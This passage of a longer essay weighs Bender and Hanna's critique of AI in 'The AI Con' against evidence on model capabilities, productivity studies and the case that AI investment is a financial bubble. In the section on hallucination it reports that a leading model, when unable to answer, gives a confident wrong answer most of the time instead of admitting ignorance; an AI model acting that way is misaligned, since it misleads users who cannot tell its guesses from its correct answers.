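A simpler problem with using the octopus against today's products is that Bender and Koller applied the argument only to systems that learn solely by predicting text. They say that a system might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from records of whether a conversation succeeded. They also discuss a case close to current practice, in which a model sees all the Java code on GitHub but never what any program does when it runs. They say this model couldn't learn to execute a program. Colleagues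 pointed out that the code would include unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller agreed that a system could conceivably learn the meaning of Java from those tests, if its developers equipped it to interpret them.

Training on checked results closely resembles this, and developers also train models on images and people's ratings. So the argument, as Bender and Koller stated it, doesn't cover ChatGPT or Claude. That doesn't prove these systems understand, since passing tests connects a model to the world only weakly and teaches it little about what a worried customer wants. But anyone who thinks the additional training makes no difference has to argue for that separately, because the octopus story doesn't show it.

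### What the models can do

The 2020 paper gives another reason for caution, which has held up better. It cites Niven and Kao, who found that BERT, a Google language model, did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments. When they added versions of the questions with one part negated, its score fell to chance. BERT had been relying on words that tended to appear with the right answer.

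A proof checker is much harder to fool in this way. Lean, the one most used for recent AI results, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. The result doesn't depend on common ground with the author or on guesses about what the author meant.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results by its AI systems, including a proof of Subhash Khot's Unique Games Conjecture. The theorem concerns problems such as dividing a network in two to cut as many links as possible. Finding the best answer is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a huge family of problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. People therefore settle for approximations, and the theorem implies that for many such problems even slightly beating a standard approximation is NP-hard too. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out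 a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of an AI proof.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) notes that the Unique Games proof, like some of the other results, has a Lean certificate. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had been trying to prove the conjecture for as long as he had known her. She complained that the paper was "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". The citations were often irrelevant, and she compared the style to that of someone on psychedelics. But she found that the proof relied on a completely new and bizarre code (a scheme for representing information).

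The paper is terribly written, but its theorem is true. This is nearly the opposite of what the parrot argument would lead us to expect, which is text that reads well but has no meaning. When Aaronson wrote, it appeared that nobody had yet understood the proof, so the meaning can't have come from its readers.

In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had got a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis from Anthropic's models. The original hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the count of prime numbers can differ from a simple estimate. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, added a note for readers who missed the irony of his title and scolded him for insulting the models. He also observes that several AI results had needed retracting, but none that had a Lean certificate.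 Bender and Hanna can fairly point to those retractions, which show that the same kind of system can produce a convincing but wrong proof.

*The AI Con* came out more than a year before these proofs. A defender of the book could say that a formal proof is just symbols, which an octopus good at patterns might handle well. That is a reasonable point about understanding, although Bender and Koller treated even three plus five as something a system has to interpret in "the world of arithmetic". But this point doesn't support the claim that the models can't do difficult intellectual work. A better reply is that OpenAI chose which results to release, and we can't tell from a list of successes how often the models fail.

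That requires tests that count failures. METR, an evaluation group, times skilled people on tasks and gives the same tasks to models. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the horizon of public models at up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 it was about an hour, on mostly software tasks.

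A program that succeeds half the time isn't reliable enough for a company that wants to leave it unsupervised. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training on checked results works best where a computer can do the checking, so we should expect the models to look most impressive in mathematics and code. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI Snake Oil*, said he wasn't surprised that they fell short on open-ended work.

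Language models also still make things up. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second to Claude Fable 5.2 both overall and in factual knowledge. Yet at its highest effort setting, when it could not answer a question correctly, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know. At that rate, a model that got 60 questions out of 100 right would get about 24 wrong and admit that it didn't know the other 16, and someone using it couldn't tell the wrong answers from the right ones.

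A language model can rank near the top of an overall index and still guess more often than not when it lacks the answer. A buyer could easily miss this in the rankings. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its overall index in October, it gave 10% of the weight to accuracy on its test of factual knowledge and only 5% to not guessing. Bender and Hanna's suspicion of single scores for intelligence is useful here, because a high overall score can hide frequent guessing.

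### Whether they are useful

In their chapter on boosters and doomers, Bender and Hanna write that what companies are developing as AI "does not work, nor is it helpful" for an overwhelmingly large share of the world's people. That may be true of most people, many of whom have never used it, but it is little evidence of whether AI works for or helps those who have.

The best-known evidence on their side is a Danish study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025). They surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations that chatbots seemed likely to affect, including teaching, accounting, journalism and software development, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average, or roughly an hour in a 37-hour week. Humlum and Vestergaard then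 compared changes in pay and hours between workers who took up chatbots and those who didn't, and also between workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use and those whose employers didn't. They found no significant effect on pay or hours, and could rule out one larger than 1%.

An hour a week is a real benefit, but it is far smaller than the upheaval that companies and consultants were forecasting at the time, and Bender and Hanna were right about that. But Humlum and Vestergaard ran their surveys in late 2023 and late 2024, when most people used a chatbot by typing in a question and copying out the answer, so the study doesn't measure the value of a program that works alone for hours.

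Newer studies deal mainly with programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment METR ran with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. For each task, the researchers decided at random whether the programmer could use AI. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use it, yet thought afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

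METR tried again with newer tools and reported the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Programmers from the first experiment took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though neither result ruled out a small slowdown. METR suspected that the real gain was larger, because many participants had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Newsroom America also mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November 2026, which suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. That would be a far bigger effect than the Danish one, but a leading AI company is an especially favourable workplace for AI, and outsiders can't check the redacted parts. Neither study measured how much time Danish teachers save now.

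The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog is much harsher about the book. In *"The AI Con" Con*, he says that reading it is like going back to 2020, because its picture of AI would have been accurate then and has hardly changed since. He objects that Bender and Hanna call ChatGPT souped-up autocomplete, and that they consider only text prediction and ignore what models gain from reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards good results. This is his best point. A publisher's deadlines don't excuse the omission, because OpenAI was already using people's ratings to train ChatGPT when it launched in 2022.

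He also says the book lists harms without comparing them with benefits. For instance, it discusses bad advice from therapy chatbots but not the possibility of good advice. That is fair, but he doesn't make the comparison either, and simply asserts that chatbots are remarkably good on health. He argues that AI can't be useless and also replace writers, but it can if the employer cares more about the wage bill than the writing, which was what the screenwriters feared. Like parts of the book, his list of what holds AI back, which includes being unable to use a mouse or do long tasks, quickly became outdated.

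Bentham's Bulldog says that Bender and Hanna "admit to not using the technology they discuss", though he doesn't quote the admission. Not using it would be consistent with their other views, since they recommend that everyone else refuse it and think the companies profit from other people's creative work and badly paid labour. The parrot argument gives a further reason. If fluent text makes readers see understanding that isn't there, trying a chatbot for an afternoon is a poor way to judge it. METR's first experiment supports this point, because programmers who used AI tools for real work believed the tools had sped them up when they had actually slowed them down.

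But a critic who distrusts personal impressions needs some other evidence, and Bender skipped the GPT-4 output in the "Sparks" paper. She was more curious in 2019, when she and Koller gave GPT-2 a longer version of the bear question and printed the first five continuations without selecting among them. Repeating that with a current model would take a few minutes.

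## How the critique compares with the financial bubble case

Supporters of the bubble case claim that investment in AI and the prices of AI companies far exceed what the business can earn. A chatbot can save its users time and still lose money for the company that runs it. Ed Zitron, who writes the newsletter Where's Your Ed At and hosts the podcast Better Offline, has argued the bubble case at great length. His tone is at least as rude as Bender and Hanna's, but he spends more of his time on company accounts.

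### Zitron's argument

Zitron (2026) argues in *AI Had Better Work Out* that companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars to make "single-digit billions of dollars maybe, some day", and that even this depends on somebody finishing the data centers and on OpenAI and Anthropic being able to pay for them.

Microsoft, Google and Amazon buy chips, mostly from Nvidia, put them in data centers and rent out the computing power. Zitron argues in *The AI Industry Is Losing* that only OpenAI and Anthropic want computing power on anything like the scale being built, and that both rely on investors, including those same three companies, to pay for it. By his figures, OpenAI lost $20.9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.04 billion. The two labs account for at least half of the big cloud companies' contracted but undelivered work, around $748 billion. He thinks the cloud companies need $2 trillion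 of new revenue by 2030 to justify their spending.

Debt makes this more dangerous. Oracle owed $129.5 billion at the end of May 2026 and had signed another $260 billion of leases that hadn't started yet. It is counting on OpenAI, which has promised to buy $300 billion of computing. In Where's Your Ed At's *What If...We're In An AI Bubble?*, Zitron argues that if OpenAI collapsed, Oracle would be destitute, the chip maker Cerebras would lose over 80% of its revenue, and CoreWeave, which rents out data centers, would break the terms of its loans. Ordinary savers would suffer too. Zitron calculates that nine companies tied to AI make up 46.5% of the NASDAQ 100, which fell 77% in the dot-com crash. He also calculates that shares are now 37.9% of American household wealth, up from 25.9% at the end of 2000.

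The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, is also worried. It warned in its 2026 annual report that disappointing returns could make lenders pull back suddenly and turn the boom into a long slump.

Zitron is less reliable when he attacks other people's numbers. The research firm Exponential View estimated that AI sales outside China came to $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, slightly more than the $21 billion of value that the industry's AI equipment lost (its depreciation). Zitron replied that Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone had $33.44 billion of depreciation. But those figures appear to be company totals, which would include assets such as Amazon's warehouses, and Exponential View meant to count only AI equipment. His complaint that the firm didn't publish its data is fairer. The comparison also depends heavily on how long the chips last.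 Exponential View assumed six years. If they last only three, their annual depreciation doubles and the small surplus probably becomes a loss.

The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* replies to Zitron by concentrating on what has changed. AI has become much cheaper to run for a given quality, about 30% of Fortune 500 companies have contracts with a leading AI startup, and more than half of Americans use a chatbot at least weekly. Anyone who calls AI a bubble in 2026 therefore has to show either that revenue from this much business can't cover the cost of construction or that the customers won't stay. Zitron mostly argues the first, and he could be right even if chatbots were excellent. People who bought technology shares in early 2000 lost most of their money even though the web turned out to matter a great deal.

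### What the two camps share

Bender and Hanna and the critics who call AI a financial bubble all think that inflated promises attract capital. Zitron (2026), in *Bursting Bubbles*, blames reporters who believe anything with a large number or a big company attached to it, and says AI's returns and capabilities "have been and are overstated". Bender and Hanna would agree on both points.

The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow explains why companies that are already rich would need to exaggerate. In *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI* (2025), a lecture published on his blog, Pluralistic, he notes that investors value Amazon at 36 times its yearly earnings and the retailer Target at only ten, because they expect Amazon to keep growing. A company that already has most of its market can't grow much, so it needs a new story about growth or its share price will collapse. In early 2022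 Facebook reported slightly slower American growth than it had expected, and its market value fell by $240 billion in a day. Doctorow thinks the current story is that AI will replace workers, and that the boss and the AI company will split the wages those workers would have earned.

Bender and Hanna have also used evidence from the bubble debate. In *"AI" skepticism went mainstream this week* (2025), published by Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, they collected headlines about a coming crash and cited MIT as reporting that 95% of companies' generative AI pilots were producing no returns.

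The 95% figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, which Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) wrote for an MIT project called NANDA. They interviewed people from 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior managers at conferences and reviewed over 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. Kevin Werbach, a professor at Wharton, complained in LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what's going wrong?* (2025) that the researchers don't explain how they got this figure. It is most likely based on a chart about AI tools made for a particular task, which shows that 60% of organisations had looked into such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had put one into successful use.

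The 95% includes every organisation that didn't succeed, even the 80% that never ran a pilot. Among those that did run one, one in four succeeded. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who criticised the report in a 2026 episode, compares the headline to announcing that 95% of people on a dating app have failing marriages, when most of them have never been on a date. If the figure comes from the 52 interviews, as he suspects, the successful 5% is two or three organisations. Challapally and colleagues are partly responsible for the confusion, because they call the figure a "95% failure rate" themselves.

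Their test of success was also strict and vague. A pilot succeeded only if users or executives had remarked on a "marked and sustained" effect on productivity or profit. A pilot that broke even would fail, and a good one might fail because its manager didn't mention the effect.

In the same report, workers at over 90% of the companies said they regularly used personal AI tools for their jobs, though only 40% of the companies had bought a subscription. One corporate lawyer, whose firm had spent $50,000 on a contract analysis tool, kept going back to ChatGPT because its drafts were better. A company can therefore get no measurable return from its official AI project while its staff find chatbots useful, so the report is poor support for the idea that the technology doesn't help anyone.

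Bender and Hanna tell readers to ask who gains from a claim, and that question would have been useful here. Wiblin found that all four people behind the report were developing or selling AI agents, and they recommended agents, including their own project's, as the cure for the failures they described. But almost nobody could check this in August 2025, because the link to the report led to a form for requesting a copy, which was a reason to wait before relying on the report.

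### An invented firm

Suppose a firm replaces some of its customer support staff with a chatbot. It saves $5 million a year in wages and pays the vendor $1 million. Some customers get fed up and leave, which costs the firm another $0.5 million. The firm ends up $3.5 million better off.

If the chatbot costs the vendor $1.5 million a year to run, the vendor loses $0.5 million, and a bubble sceptic will object that investors are subsidising it. If it costs $0.6 million, the vendor makes $0.4 million and that objection no longer applies. Bender and Hanna object in both cases, because people have lost their jobs and customers get worse help. They should arguably mind the profitable version more, since the vendor can afford to keep it going.

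The bubble case can also hold when the chatbot does no harm to jobs or service. Suppose the firm keeps all its staff and uses the chatbot only at night, when nobody used to answer, and it works well. If the vendor still spends $1.5 million to earn $1 million, the bubble sceptic has the same complaint as before. Bender and Hanna would have little to say about jobs or service, although they could still object to how the vendor got its training data.

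A loss today doesn't prove a bubble, either. In the first version, the vendor could double its price to $2 million, cover its costs and still leave the firm $2.5 million ahead. It would have to keep losing money only if something held the price down, such as a rival offering the same service for less. There is some early evidence of how customers respond when AI companies pass on more of their costs. According to Where's Your Ed At's *The Hater's Guide To The AI Bubble 3.0*, OpenAI and Anthropic began charging business customers by the token in the first quarter of 2026, and some of those customers used up a year's budget in a few months. Companies have begun to cap their spending.

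The $0.5 million also leaves out customers who put up with bad answers, because it counts only those who go elsewhere. Customers who stay cost the firm nothing. A government benefits office could make its service much worse without losing any income, since its clients have nowhere else to go. Bender and Hanna's warnings about chatbots in public services are strongest here, and a financial analyst looking only at the accounts would miss the problem.

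### What a crash would leave behind

Critics who expect a crash disagree about what would follow. In "The Grimy Residue of the AI Bubble", an essay for the podcast's newsletter, Hanna expects lasting damage. She imagines a sticky residue "coating creative industries with a thick, sooty grime". Artists' jobs would be gone or in danger, and the emissions would already be in the air.

Doctorow expects some of that too, but he also sees things worth salvaging. In Pluralistic's *The AI that we'll have after AI* (2025), he compares AI with WorldCom, the telecoms company that collapsed in a huge fraud and left behind fibre-optic cable that still carries his internet connection. He predicts that an AI crash will leave cheap chips, skilled programmers looking for work, and open models that anyone can download. He already runs several on a laptop. He also describes a voice assistant that the engineer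 Pete Warden demonstrated, which runs on a chip costing a few dollars and could tell you why your dishwasher isn't draining.

The cheap chips are the weak part of this argument. Doctorow says in the same post that they wear out in two or three years, which is one of his reasons for thinking AI companies can't earn their money back. If he is right, people who buy them at bankruptcy sales will get hardware that will soon wear out. Open models are more likely to stay useful, because a downloaded file doesn't wear out, though they might stop improving. Zitron suspects that the best of them improve by copying the outputs of American companies' models, and that would end if those companies stopped training new ones.

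Doctorow's view on jobs is close to Hanna's. He calls AI "the asbestos in the walls of our technological society", and thinks companies that fire experienced people won't be able to find and rehire most of them when the AI goes away. But he told Salon, in *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), that AI is not immoral in itself. He would call most of it a plugin, an ordinary addition to software people already have. He also thinks treating AI as uniquely wicked is a tactical mistake, because it makes the technology seem extraordinary, which helps the people selling it. That puts him at odds with Bender, who has come to see talk of responsible use as untenable.

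Doctorow wants to burst the bubble early, since by his count it doubled from $700 billion to $1.4 trillion in a year. He advises attacking the claim that AI can do your job and leaving the rest alone. In the Pluralistic lecture, he argues that deepfakes and AI art bring in so little money that banning them would hardly affect investment. This strategy depends heavily on AI being unable to do the job. He thinks it can't because it is "a word guessing program", a description that, like Bender's, leaves out most of the later training.

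The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus shares much of Bender and Hanna's criticism of LLMs but not their aims. He was criticising neural networks well before ChatGPT, partly for unreliable reasoning, and in 2023 he asked whether generative AI would fail commercially. But he wants better AI, and has long argued for combining neural networks with explicit symbols, rules and models of the world. He also signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause on the largest systems. The recent mathematical proofs give his view some support, since language models wrote them and a symbolic program, Lean, checked them. Marcus objects to spending a trillion dollars on LLMs partly because the money could have gone to a more promising method. He would welcome a support chatbot that never made things up, but Bender and Hanna would still be concerned about what happened to the support staff.

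### The figures from late 2026

Anthropic's accounts are the best test of the bubble case so far, because the company had to publish them before selling shares to the public. Fortune's "Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter..." (November 2026) reported revenue of $17 billion for the quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. If Zitron's "single-digit billions" refers to revenue, Anthropic alone exceeded that in one quarter. He may still be right if he means profit, because Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit the quarter before.

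That loss is only about three cents for each dollar of revenue. OpenAI's 2025 loss was far larger relative to its revenue, so Zitron's argument about costs looks much stronger for OpenAI than for Anthropic. Anthropic's revenue is also evidence that many customers want the product, but it is weaker evidence against Bender and Hanna, because the invented firm would pay for a chatbot even if it gave the firm's customers worse service.

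The best evidence for the bubble case is the roughly $895 billion of future spending commitments that Anthropic also disclosed, mostly for computing and infrastructure. They equal about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so the company has to grow several times over. Its growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Even 47% a quarter would more than quadruple revenue in a year, but no company can keep that up for long. *Exit Liquidity* (Zitron, 2026) puts the obligations that Anthropic can't cancel at over $430 billion. Zitron believes the company chose to sell shares now because its accounts will never look this good again.

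Whether AI companies can keep growing depends partly on what their customers get for the money. McKinsey's "The state of AI in 2026" (August 2026) found that 37% of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Zitron quotes a gloomier finding from Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, of "zero financial payoff" outside the technology sector. Slok bases this on profit margins and revenue per worker, which are rising at the seven biggest technology companies and flat at the other 493 in the S&P 500. The two findings are compatible, since 37% of companies could have gains too small to show up in the average. Slok's averages also don't show how those 493 companies would have done without AI.

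Both findings support the bubble case, because customers who see no gain may stop paying. They also support Bender and Hanna's claim that companies oversell AI to managers, but they provide little information about the harm. The invented firm would be among McKinsey's 37%, and its $3.5 million comes from cutting wages. If that share doubled next year, the cause could be better tools or more layoffs, and the difference would matter to Bender and Hanna.

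Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company sold them at $83, raising $81 billion, and raised another $26 billion privately, according to *Heads they win. Tails you lose* (Blakeley, 2026). They opened at $111.50, closed at $97 and had fallen to around $85 when Blakeley wrote two days later. She considers this a textbook bubble, but also says that most new shares jump and then fall back, so two days of prices are weak evidence. Matt Scherer was the guest on Bender and Hanna's June 2026 episode "When the Bubble Bursts". Before the sale, he argued in *The Anthropic IPO is a matter of Wall Street vs Main Street* (2026) that it might prop up shaky AI stocks while leaving ordinary people more exposed to a crash.

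In an interview with the Seattle television station KIRO 7 that day, *UW researcher warns AI hype masks real damage* (2026), Bender listed harms to the environment, labour, education and healthcare. She said regulators should listen to people who lose their work "because their boss says a machine can do their job". Those harms don't depend on the share price. But she also worried that so much capital would let the industry influence officials and turn their attention to hypothetical dangers. A crash would reduce that influence, because AI companies would have less money to spend on lobbying.
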